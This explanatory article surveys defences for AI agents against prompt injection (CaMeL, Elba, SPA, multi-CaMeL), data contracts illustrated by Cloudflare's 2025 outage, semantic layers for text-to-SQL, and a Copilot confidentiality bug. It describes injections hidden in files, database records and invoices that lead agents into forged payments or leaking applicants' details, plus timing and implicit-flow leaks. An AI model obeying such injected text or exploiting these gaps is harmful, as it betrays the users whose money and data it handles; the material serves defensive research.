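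Recent models are still not immune to injections. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. To simulate an attack that always works on the model, they altered Elba so that any sub-agent that read an injection carried it out. Across 735 runs per model, between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the number of runs that completed their work, from 523 to 351 with Opus 4.7.

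This is better evidence for enforcement than another test in which none of the standard attacks succeed. A guarantee is most valuable when the model fails, and it is hard to estimate how often the model will fail against attacks nobody has written yet. The guarantee may justify halving the number of tasks an agent finishes alone if the agent can move money, but it may not if the agent only posts to an internal channel.

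### Tasks that need the data first

Some requests can't become a fixed program because the steps are in the data. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In Garby and colleagues' rerun, the privileged model solved this by writing a loop with a branch for each tool and using the file's text to select the branch. Without policies, an attacker who controlled the file could use any of those tools, even though the program never changed.

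Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at almost every step, because they have to see a page before they know where to click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model prepare for many possible screens. The resulting programs had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

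A misleading page can still steer such a program into the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. CaMeL's policies offer little help because a click has no fixed meaning for them to refer to. Unlike "send an email", "click at this position" might close a notice or delete a file.

Elba lets the agent read first and plan afterwards. The model writes a short program in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it may have. A type checker rejects any program that could do more than its type allows. The program can read some data and call the model again to write the next program, under the same limits or stricter ones. When a sub-agent reads untrusted data, everything it does next becomes untrusted too. The label therefore applies to a whole context again, but only within that sub-agent.

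With policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. It took about three times as long.

Types can also stop an agent from inventing records. In another test, Elba's agent could write a citation to a file only if the citation had the type "Trusted". Only a function that fetched entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, could produce that type. None of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The rule works like Data Flow Control's grounding rule for expenses, and it also depends on the database being right.

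### Leaks through what a program does

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of Denning's implicit flows. If a program changes a public variable from "no" to "yes" because a confidential salary is above a threshold, CaMeL marks the variable as confidential. If the salary is lower, the assignment never runs, so the interpreter can't label its result. The variable stays public, and anyone who reads "no" can infer that the salary isn't above the threshold.

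The second gap is outside the interpreter, where ordinary Python code that CaMeL doesn't track starts another attempt when one fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a suitable series of attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An outsider who can only edit data would probably struggle to exploit either gap, since the program comes from the user's request. The gaps matter more if the privileged model makes a mistake or works against its user.

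Timing can leak information too. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an example in which Alice approves the exact text of a reply and an injected instruction tries to send a private value first. The software allows the injected message only if the value equals the approved text. The recipient sees the same single message either way, but it arrives a step earlier when the two match. Someone who times the agent's replies can therefore learn whether they match, even though Alice approved the text of every message sent. A company that wants to rule out such leaks must first decide what an attacker could observe.

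Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to address the gaps in CaMeL, in which every operation propagates labels. They proved in Lean that confidential inputs can't affect what a public observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes. Randori, an agent they built in this language, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

### False content and faulty policies

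Both of Randori's failures came from the same pairing of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had to declare the file trustworthy to do the task, so the forged payment request passed every check. One of the two successful injections in the original CaMeL evaluation was the same case. In the other, the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a success for the attacker.

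CaMeL's records cannot expose a forged invoice, just as Data Flow Control cannot expose a forged receipt. A company could catch the forgery by requiring every new account number to match its supplier list, but this would also block the first payment to every new supplier until a person had checked the details.

Someone also has to write these rules, which Willison considers the main weakness of CaMeL because even security specialists find policies hard to get right. *The Same Zero* describes a small mistake of this kind in a different defence. That defence looked for a message's destination in fields with singular names, such as "recipient". AgentDojo's email tool calls the field "recipients" and has further fields for copies, so the check didn't cover any of them.

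CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program starts:

1. Software converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take.
2. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule.
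3. If it finds one, it gives the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program.

This can catch a missing approval before the agent spends an hour on the earlier steps. Because the map simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe programs.

### Other agents and later requests

The records of where each value came from can be lost when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent included a summary of untrusted database records in its instructions to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole text as a request from its user, so its privileged model read an injection hidden in the database records and sent job applicants' details to an outsider.

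Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, whose text may not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries all other values with their records attached. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

An agent that remembers earlier work needs a similar separation between one day and the next. In an example from Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has planted an instruction or a false account number in the invoice, it can lie dormant overnight. SPA handles the two requests as follows:

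1. On Monday, it stores the invoice with its confidentiality and integrity labels, and separately stores a description of what the invoice is.
2. On Tuesday, the planning model sees only the description and writes a complete plan that refers to the invoice.
3. Before anything runs, SPA restores the labels and checks every step of the plan, including both sides of each branch.
4. If a step breaks a rule, SPA ends the request and doesn't ask the model to try again.

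The third step avoids the gap that Garby and colleagues found in untaken branches, and the fourth removes automatic retries.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into series of requests. When the agent needed an earlier result and it was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with the label checks and 0.3% without them, but the researchers acknowledge that these attacks barely tested delayed injections. The checks had a much clearer effect on task completion, which fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

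Most of that loss came from plans that passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input, as Tuesday's payment does. If the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, SPA blocks the payment whether the invoice is forged or genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest letting a system raise the trust level of a single value after an explicit check, so that someone could confirm the account number without vouching for the rest of the invoice.

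## The 2025 Cloudflare outage and contracts on what data must look like and mean

CaMeL and SPA can block a payment if its account number comes from an untrusted source, but neither would catch a mistake in data from a trusted one. On 18 November 2025, a mistake of that kind took down much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The cause was a file that Cloudflare's software had built from the company's own database. Cloudflare (2025) explained the failure in detail the same day and called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

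### A permission change that doubled a file

Bot Management, one of Cloudflare's products, uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it looks automated. Customers use the scores to block bots. The model reads a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it takes into account. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine on its network so that the model could keep up with new attacks. The failure developed as follows:

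1. Cloudflare's ClickHouse database spreads its data over many machines. Users query tables in a database called "default", and the software fetches the rows from underlying tables in a second database called "r0". It used a shared system account for this.
2. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that these queries could run under each user's own account, which would allow finer limits and access rules. Users already had implicit access to the r0 tables. The change made that access explicit, so users could now also see descriptions of those tables' columns.
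3. The query behind the feature file asked for the name and type of every column in the table http_requests_features. It didn't specify a database, because it relied on an old assumption that only "default" would appear in the answer. It now listed the r0 columns too, which more than doubled the number of rows.
4. The proxy, the software that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.
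5. The new version of the proxy detected that the file was over the limit, but its code didn't handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots then turned away many real visitors.

The engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The network was recovering and failing because they were updating the database cluster in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. At 14:24 the engineers stopped distributing new files. By 14:30 they had manually installed an earlier file and most traffic was flowing, and by 17:06 every service had recovered.

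The outage was an example of the third failure mode, malformed or misread data. No account exceeded its permissions. If the query's account had been unable to read r0, the duplicates would not have appeared, but the account needed that access to fetch its data. A provenance record wouldn't have helped, because it would have correctly shown that Cloudflare's own generator had made the file.

Cloudflare's new proxy did enforce a rule on the data, the limit of 200 features. But the check ran at the last possible moment, on machines across the network, and the software could only crash when the file failed. The outage therefore shows that it matters where data are checked, as well as whether they are checked.

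### A contract for the feature file

A data contract could have stated what the file had to contain. In the format of the Open Data Contract Standard, its main rules might look like this:

```
schema:
  - name: bot_features
    properties:
      - name: feature_name
        quality:
          - type: library
            metric: duplicateValues
            mustBe: 0
      - name: source_database
        required: true
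    quality:
      - type: library
        metric: rowCount
        mustBeBetween: [1, 200]
      - type: sql
        query: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bot_features
               WHERE source_database <> 'default'
        mustBe: 0
```

The first rule forbids duplicate names, so it would catch even one repeated column. The row count protects the proxy's memory and also rejects an empty file. Alone, it would have been a weak safeguard, because doubling about 60 features gives only about 120. Cloudflare doesn't explain in its account how the file passed the limit of 200. If the file had stopped at 120, the proxy would have loaded it without crashing and fed the model every feature twice.

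The last rule, that every feature comes from the "default" database, is the assumption that failed. Checking it would require the query to return the database name with each column, which amounts to a small provenance record in every row. Anyone who had known about the problem could have fixed it more simply by adding a condition to the query. The uniqueness rule is more useful because an engineer could have written it years earlier without foreseeing a change to permissions.

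The software should check these rules before it publishes the file:

1. The query writes a new file to a holding area.
2. A checker tests the file against the contract.
3. If the file passes, the software sends it to the network and keeps a copy as the last good file.
4. If the file fails, every machine keeps using the last good file, and the software alerts an engineer.

On 18 November, the bot model would have worked for a while with a slightly old list of features. The engineers would have received a message about duplicate names instead of diagnosing a network that seemed to be under attack. They eventually did the fourth step by hand at 14:30.

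The proxy still needs its own check, with the same fallback, because a file can become corrupted on the way or reach a machine by another route. Cloudflare's planned remedies include treating its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Before that work was complete, a second configuration change caused a network failure of about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered software vulnerability. A contract on the bot features would not have covered that change.

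### The Open Data Contract Standard

Bitol, which publishes the standard, divides a contract into eleven sections. The rules above belong in the schema and data quality sections. The other nine cover the contract's identity and version, references to related definitions, the servers that hold the data, the team responsible, the roles that may have access, support channels, service levels, price, and custom additions. Cloudflare could have used the service levels section to require a new file every five minutes and the team section to record whom to alert. A contract can also describe agents' permissions in the roles section, but another system has to enforce them.

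Version 3.1, which Bitol released in December 2025, lets a contract state how columns relate, for example that every customer number in an orders table must exist in the customer table. Users can also schedule checks on service levels, such as how old the data may be. *ODCS v3.1.0 is here* (2025) adds that contracts can now specify time zones and date formats. Bitol considers stricter validation of the contract itself the most important change. Earlier versions accepted fields that the standard didn't define, so a misspelled heading could have passed as a custom addition while the rules under it had no effect.

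DataHub, which makes a catalogue for company data, observes in *Open Data Contract Standard* that the format describes what a producer publishes and isn't really an agreement between the producer and a particular user. In Cloudflare's case, the limit of 200 came from the proxy that used the file, while the query that produced the file had no such limit. If the database team had written the contract alone, it could easily have left that limit out.

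Version 3.2, which became the current release in 2026, adds a "context" block for AI agents. *the meta standard nobody asked for* (2026), a blog post that urges companies to adopt Bitol's standards, includes an example of this block for a table of orders. The example contains an instruction to use the table for revenue analysis, a definition of a completed order as one that has shipped or arrived, and a ban on results below country level.

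The ban on detailed results is only text for the model to read, so an agent that misunderstands it or follows an injected instruction instead can still ask the database for one customer's orders. Data Flow Control could enforce the same rule by adding a condition to the query. A context block can help a cooperative agent do the right thing, but it shouldn't be a company's only protection for personal data.

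Converting a contract to another format may also remove or weaken its rules. The same post converts the contract into two formats that appeared in 2026: Apache Ossie, which standardises business metrics, and Google's Open Knowledge Format. Both keep the column names and descriptions but lose the rule that an order total can't be negative. They also turn the ban on detailed results into ordinary text, where an agent can't distinguish a prohibition from a suggestion. The post was written by someone with an interest in Bitol's format, but the problem is real. It is another form of the seventh failure mode, because the copy the agent reads is missing a rule from the original.

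### Checking the document and checking the data

"Valid contract" can mean that someone filled in the contract correctly or that the data comply with it. In Data Contract CLI, an open-source tool, the "lint" command checks the document, while "test" connects to the database and checks the data. Another tool, described in odcs' *Enterprise evaluation brief*, checks only the document and lists running quality rules on live data as out of scope. Cloudflare's contract would have passed a lint check all day on 18 November, regardless of what the feature file contained.

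Whether a test can enforce a rule also depends on the rule's type. Bitol's *Data Quality* lists four types: plain text, ready-made checks from a library, SQL queries, and custom rules for particular products. Data Contract CLI's *Define your Quality Rules* describes text rules as "for documentation only". If an engineer had written "feature names should be unique" as a text rule, the test command would not have checked it. GovTech Data Practice's *Data Contracts*, from Singapore's government technology agency, includes a stricter rule in its example contract for public housing prices, which counts badly formatted months with an SQL query and requires the count to be zero.

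A check also has to run before anyone uses the data. The example contract for orders schedules its check for 20:00 every day, which may be enough for a weekly sales report. On that schedule, a check of Cloudflare's feature file would have run almost three hours after the outage ended.

AI agents that build their own data pipelines need such checks between steps, because one bad step can spoil everything after it. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which a planning agent writes a contract for each step's input and output columns. The system tests each step on 10, then 100, then 1,000 rows before running it on all the data. A separate monitor with fixed rules checks for sudden changes, such as a jump in the number of rows or missing values, and can stop the run without calling a language model. Such a monitor could well have detected that Cloudflare's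 file had doubled in size. But the planning agent bases the contracts on its own understanding of the task, so if it has misunderstood what a column means, the contract may repeat the mistake. Khurana doesn't claim that the system guarantees correct meaning when there is no known answer to compare with.

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to an agent's database queries. The agent must state its purpose before it gets access to a dataset. Before running a query, the software confirms that access is still active and evaluates the query against the contract and the company's policies. The paper calls the contract's clauses "hard constraints", but a GPT model does the evaluation, so it is only as reliable as the model's judgement. The DAPLab tests described earlier showed how badly language models can do at this kind of work. Sixteen experts gave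 favourable feedback after a demonstration, but the researchers didn't measure how many forbidden queries got through.

### A column called "revenue"

Structural checks can't tell an agent what a number means. Suppose a shop sold three laptops in March for $1,000 each, and one customer returned theirs for a full refund. Gross revenue was $3,000 and net revenue was $2,000. A manager asks an agent for net revenue. The database has a column called "revenue" in the orders table and a separate table of refunds, but nothing states whether the shop has already subtracted refunds from the revenue column. The agent's answer depends on what it guesses:

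| The agent's query | If the column holds gross revenue | If the column holds net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the column | $3,000 (wrong) | $2,000 (right) |
| Add up the column and subtract refunds | $2,000 (right) | $1,000 (wrong) |

Both queries run without error and return plausible amounts of money. The column has the right type, no missing values and no negative numbers, so it passes every structural rule. A one-line definition of the column, such as "order value in US dollars, excluding sales tax and before refunds", would remove the ambiguity.

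Someone who had worked at the shop for a year would probably know this already. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage, 2026) argues that companies built their data systems for human analysts, who bring context and scepticism, while agents act confidently on whatever they receive. That is too sweeping, since an agent can ask a question or decline to answer. But it first has to recognise that "revenue" is ambiguous, and nothing in the column's name or contents shows this.

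Companies write such definitions in two main forms. A semantic layer maps business terms such as "net revenue" to particular tables, columns and formulas. An ontology describes the concepts in a field and how they relate, for example that every refund belongs to an order, and can include the same mappings. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, the model then only has to match the question to defined terms, which software can turn into a query.

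### Experiments with written definitions

In the best-known early result, from *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered 16.7% of questions about an insurance database when it wrote SQL and 54.2% when it queried a version of the data organised by an ontology. A follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), raised the figure to 72.55% by having ordinary software check each query against the ontology and asking the model to repair any that failed.

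GPT-4 is now old, and newer models do much better on the same questions. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) cites a 2026 test by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Without the layer, but with tables that dbt Labs had restructured for analysis, GPT-5.3-Codex answered 84.1% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.0%. With the layer, they reached 100% and 98.2%. One might conclude from the scores without the layer that models will soon make written definitions unnecessary.

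Rumiantsau and Fokeev's own experiment suggests otherwise. They work at Cube, another company that sells semantic layers. They asked three models 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables, once with only the database's structure and once with an additional document of about 9,000 characters. An analyst had written the document, which defined measures such as gross margin and explained the dataset's quirks. Each model had one attempt and couldn't look at the data first. After the researchers excluded one question that was too heavy for the database to run, these were the shares of correct answers:

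| Model | Structure only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The gains were statistically significant, but the differences between models were not. One table recorded the stock in each shop every day, and models without the document often added up all the days, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and found nothing, because the data ended in 2009.

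The size of the gain probably depends on the test. The company deliberately included questions that depended on quirks explained in its document, and a language model graded the answers. An agent that could explore the tables would notice that the data stop in 2009, but it couldn't learn from them that this retailer uses "sales" to mean online sales by default. Even with the document, the models got almost a third of the answers wrong.

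Human experts have the same problem. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD, a 2023 benchmark in which questions can come with a sentence of background knowledge. Adding that sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 35% to 55% and human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't reliably deduce a convention that a company never recorded.

### Enforcing a definition

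In Cube's test, the model could ignore the document. Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOnto*, tested how much it helps to enforce the definitions. Their ontology has three parts,

O = (E, M, G),

where E contains the entities and their relationships, M the definitions of metrics, and G the mappings from both to tables and columns in the database. AgentOnto uses these parts as follows:

1. It matches the request to entries in the ontology and writes a plan that refers to them.
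2. It checks that the plan uses only the entities in E, follows the rules for metrics in M, and has every mapping it needs in G.
3. If the plan passes, the software translates it into SQL using G and runs the query.
4. If information is missing, the agent asks the user for clarification. If the data can't answer the request, it reports that.

The researchers used 606 requests about two public datasets, one on countries' development and one on air pollution in the United States. Of these, 456 had an answer, 58 needed clarification and 92 were impossible to answer from the data. The same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, handled every request under each of four conditions. The table gives averages across the two datasets:

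| What guided the model | Requests handled correctly | Wrong results among those it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| Business documents | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| The ontology, as text to read | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| The same ontology, with plans checked against it | 95.9% | 5.5% |

Giving the model the ontology to read roughly doubled its accuracy, and the checked process nearly doubled it again with the same ontology. This is the strongest evidence in this group that where software applies a definition matters as much as the definition itself. It fits the Cloudflare case, where the limit of 200 existed but took effect too late. It is also a reason to doubt how much a context block can achieve alone.

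The 95.9% calls for some caution because the researchers used a model from the same family to build the reference answers, and three of the five work for a company, Omaha AIGC. Accuracy also depended heavily on the quality of the ontology. Average accuracy was about 69% with the first ontology AgentOnto built for itself, and rose to 87.5% after AgentOnto practised on tasks it had invented and corrected the ontology twice.

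The remaining errors would be hard to notice. By the paper's figures, AgentOnto with the fixed ontology mishandled 24 requests, each time returning a wrong result instead of asking a question or declining. Dbt Labs, by contrast, found that failures with a semantic layer were usually refusals. A refusal is much safer, because the manager who asked for net revenue then knows to look elsewhere.

Another system with a semantic layer, described in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), solved 94.15% of the 547 tasks in Spider2-snow, a benchmark of realistic company databases. According to the paper, the main difficulty is maintaining the layer without fitting it to the test. If the people who write the definitions know which questions are coming, they can put the answers into the layer, and the score will overstate how well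 the system handles new questions.

More description doesn't always help. In *MCI-SQL* (2026), removing descriptions of the tables made a model's queries less accurate, but so did adding details such as the number of rows and missing values. A contract for an agent should therefore focus on what the agent can't work out from the data, such as whether revenue includes refunds.

### Many contracts, little evidence of enforcement

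*Data Products and Data Contracts in 2026* (Bange and Bigelmaier, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 308 organisations, 61% of which used data contracts in at least some areas of their operations. Of the organisations that used them everywhere, 41% had adopted the Open Data Contract Standard. Actian, which sponsored the survey, sells data management software and employs the chair of Bitol's steering committee, so it has an interest in high figures.

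The survey doesn't report how many organisations check their data against the contracts. The 61% includes both contracts that sit in a shared folder and contracts that can stop a bad file from being published. The survey found that 26% planned to make enforcement a priority in the following 12 months, but the other 74% could include companies that already enforce their contracts as well as companies that don't intend to.

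Packkildurai (2026), in *Data Contracts*, argues that the data industry has mostly produced contracts that describe data, whereas software engineers treat a specification as something a program must satisfy. The claim isn't based on a measurement, but the state of the tools gives it some support. IBM's *Ensuring data quality through data contracts* describes a feature that uses Bitol's standard as a preview, not yet supported for production. Bitol advertises rules that are "enforceable, not aspirational", but its common format for reporting the results of checks is still a draft, and Bitol advises companies not to build production systems on that format.

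Evidence from outside the industry's vendors is scarce. The *2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (Reis, 2026) covers data workers' storage, tools, use of AI and biggest bottlenecks, but its published data has no field on contracts. Neither survey provides the most useful figures, which would be the share of contracts that can block publication and how often those contracts block good data by mistake.

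### False data that satisfy the contract

False data can satisfy a contract if they look right. During the Cloudflare outage, the old proxy gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Each score was a number in the expected place, so a rule requiring a score for every request would have accepted them all. A rule requiring scores to vary would have caught the failure, since real traffic is never uniform. But that rule would have missed a fault that shuffled the scores among requests, because the overall distribution would have looked normal. Catching such errors requires comparing the data with an independent source, such as a sample of requests classified by hand.

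Wrong definitions are harder to notice because every user makes the same mistake. If the shop's contract describes the revenue column as gross when it is net, every agent that follows the contract will subtract the refunds twice. Two agents that check each other's work will agree on $1,000. Even material that researchers prepare carefully contains such mistakes. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits that found 7% to 10% of BIRD's background notes were missing or incorrect.

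A definition that was correct when written can also become wrong later. *Data Contracts for AI*, by the data catalogue vendor Atlan, gives the hypothetical example of a "status" field whose meaning shifts from "payment settled" to "order confirmed" when a company moves to a new system. The values still have the right form, so every structural check passes, and an agent may ship goods that nobody has paid for.

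AgentOnto has a partial remedy for definitions that people change on purpose. It tests each proposed change on requests whose answers should change and on others whose answers should stay the same, and adopts the change only if both conditions hold. It handled all 22 corrections in the experiment. When the researchers gave the model the same corrections as text instead, it got about 90% of the targeted requests right but failed about 11% of the requests it had previously answered correctly. The procedure starts from feedback that someone has already confirmed, so it can't help with the "status" field until a person notices that the meaning has shifted.

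A contract is no better than CaMeL or Data Flow Control at exposing a forged invoice, because the forger can make the invoice satisfy the contract's rules. Similarly, software from a genuine publisher can be malicious, as described in the section on the TanStack attack.

Contracts written for AI agents can also be misused. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in a contract's context block, so anyone who can edit the contract can direct every agent that reads it. For instance, they could redefine completed orders to include unpaid ones. A check of the document would find nothing wrong with the new wording, and a check of the data would enforce it. A company therefore has to restrict who can change a contract and have a second person review each change.

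## Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential emails whose labels were ignored

For several weeks in early 2026, the AI product Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised some emails that companies had labelled as confidential, even though the companies had set a rule to keep it from processing them. Copilot skipped a check altogether, whereas the software in the Cloudflare outage checked a sensible limit too late.

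Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Its chat feature, Copilot Chat, answers an employee's questions using emails and files that the employee can open.

### A label and a rule that refers to it

A sensitivity label is a company's own mark on an email or file, such as "Internal" or "Confidential". According to Microsoft's *Manage sensitivity labels in Office apps*, Outlook and the other Office apps store the label as metadata that identifies both it and the company. A label can also encrypt the email or file, or add a footer to it.

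Without encryption, a label doesn't keep Copilot away from the content. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. The company also needs a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, which is a set of rules on how people and software may use or send sensitive data. Microsoft describes a kind of DLP rule made for Copilot. Suppose Alice is planning layoffs:

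1. Alice writes an email about the layoffs and labels it "Confidential".
2. An administrator has set a rule that Copilot may not process anything with that label.
3. Alice asks Copilot Chat about the layoffs. Copilot searches with her permissions, so it can find only what she could open herself.
4. Copilot's software reads the label, applies the rule and keeps the email's text out of the answer. The answer may still cite the email, so Alice can open it.

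Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. The label was therefore working, although the reply revealed that the message existed.

Encryption can provide a second barrier. Before Copilot returns encrypted text, it checks whether the user has a right called EXTRACT, which allows copying. But Microsoft notes that whoever encrypts an item always keeps this right, so Copilot can return people's own encrypted messages to them unless a DLP rule prevents it. In Alice's Drafts and Sent Items folders, where she wrote and labelled the messages herself, the DLP rule was the only barrier.

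### The code error

The rule failed in exactly those two folders. The main dates in 2026 were:

- **21 January:** Customers first reported the problem, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* points out that Microsoft's own records leave it unclear whether this was the date of the first report or of a faulty update.
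- **3 February:** Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324. It blamed a "code issue" that let messages in the two folders be "picked up by Copilot even though confidential labels are set in place". Engineers began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem.
- **10 February:** Microsoft reported that the fix was still reaching customers.
- **18 February:** Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. The advisory had gone largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it at about this time.
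- **19 February:** Some customers had confirmed that the fix worked. Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed the change to business customers worldwide. It said the affected messages were ones users had written themselves and kept in those two folders in desktop Outlook. Its statement didn't include how many customers or emails were affected, and Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation or crossed boundaries inside one.

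Microsoft 365 for IT Pros counts 15 million paid Copilot seats, but that figure doesn't show how many people were affected, because the error could only occur at companies that had set such a rule.

### Already authorised to see it

Microsoft's defence was that this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." Under agent permissions there was no breach, because users could already open their own emails and Copilot was acting with their access. But Copilot did breach the label, because it processed emails that the users' company had forbidden it to process.

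The permission reading covers one important harm, somebody learning a secret they had no right to know. If Copilot had shown Alice's email to Bob, that would have been a breach under both readings. According to Microsoft this didn't happen, which makes the incident much less serious than a leak between employees.

The label reading also covers harms that can occur when the only reader is authorised. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's papers. Summarising them with Copilot would break that promise, even if only the lawyer who wrote the original saw the summary.

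Alice might also pass the information on by accident. Suppose she asks Copilot to draft an update for her team on next quarter's plans, and the draft includes a detail from her email about the layoffs. If she sends it without noticing, the detail leaks as the salaries did in the payroll example, except that a person sends the final message.

Copilot partly protects against this by giving a new document the highest-priority label among the labelled files it was created from. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since July 2026 this has applied to the files Copilot generates. He also points out that an inherited label only classifies the output, and that DLP is needed to keep Copilot from processing the source. The inherited label can also be too weak. If one source has a label for the legal team and another has a label for personnel, the new document gets only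 one of the two, whereas Denning's rule would keep both restrictions.

An attacker could also exploit Copilot's access. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that allowed what they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). A rule that keeps confidential emails out of Copilot's answers would limit what such an attacker could collect, but the code error removed that limit for two folders. Neither Microsoft nor The Stack reports that anyone took advantage of this.

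John's title refers to a comic sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" that her job ends in February. This can happen without a code error if someone has shared the file too widely. Such files used to be fairly safe because finding them took hours of searching. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told John that business permissions relied on this effort to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated. He said his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it.

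A label and a DLP rule on Brenda's file would keep its contents out of Copilot's answer even if nobody had corrected the permissions. This benefit matters less for the emails in the February incident, because their authors already knew what was in them.

In that sentence, Microsoft therefore answered only the charge that someone saw another person's confidential information. In the same statement, the company conceded that Copilot's behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is supposed to exclude protected content. It also maintained that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The settings may have remained intact, but they did not protect content from Copilot Chat wherever it failed to apply them.

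### One label, different effects

Microsoft's training material promises that "the label follows the content". Alice's email did keep its label throughout the incident. Carrying a label and enforcing it are separate jobs, and the second depends on the program that opens the content. Even without a bug, Microsoft's documentation lists large differences:

| Content | What happens when Copilot or a related agent uses it |
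|---|---|
| A labelled file open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint | A DLP rule turns off Copilot's features for the file |
| A labelled file or email that Copilot Chat finds | A DLP rule keeps the contents out of the answer, but the item may appear as a citation |
| A labelled file that Channel Agent, an assistant in Teams channels, finds | A DLP rule can't stop the agent from summarising it |
| A chat in Teams with a protective label | Copilot doesn't recognise the label |
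| An unlabelled file on a site labelled "Confidential" | The file doesn't inherit the site's label |
| A file that a user uploads with a question | The DLP software doesn't scan it |
| A calendar invite, or an email from before 2025 | The DLP rule for labels doesn't cover it |

Channel Agent checks only the permissions of the user who asks a question, although everyone in the channel can read the answer. It may therefore summarise a file for colleagues who aren't allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the user of this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

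Another setting makes the differences harder to follow. Since mid-2024, companies have been able to configure a label to stop Office programs from sending a file's contents to certain Microsoft services, including Copilot. In 2026, Microsoft extended the block in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to all its connected services that analyse content. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that the setting also disables features such as text prediction, and that administrators can see or change it only by typing commands.

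Accounts differ on what this setting does outside those programs, so an administrator who needs to know would have to test it. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* reported in 2024 that Copilot's chat app could still find and use the blocked documents. In June 2026, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wrote that Copilot could find them but not extract their contents. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Bertram quoted in October, the content "remains available" to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat.

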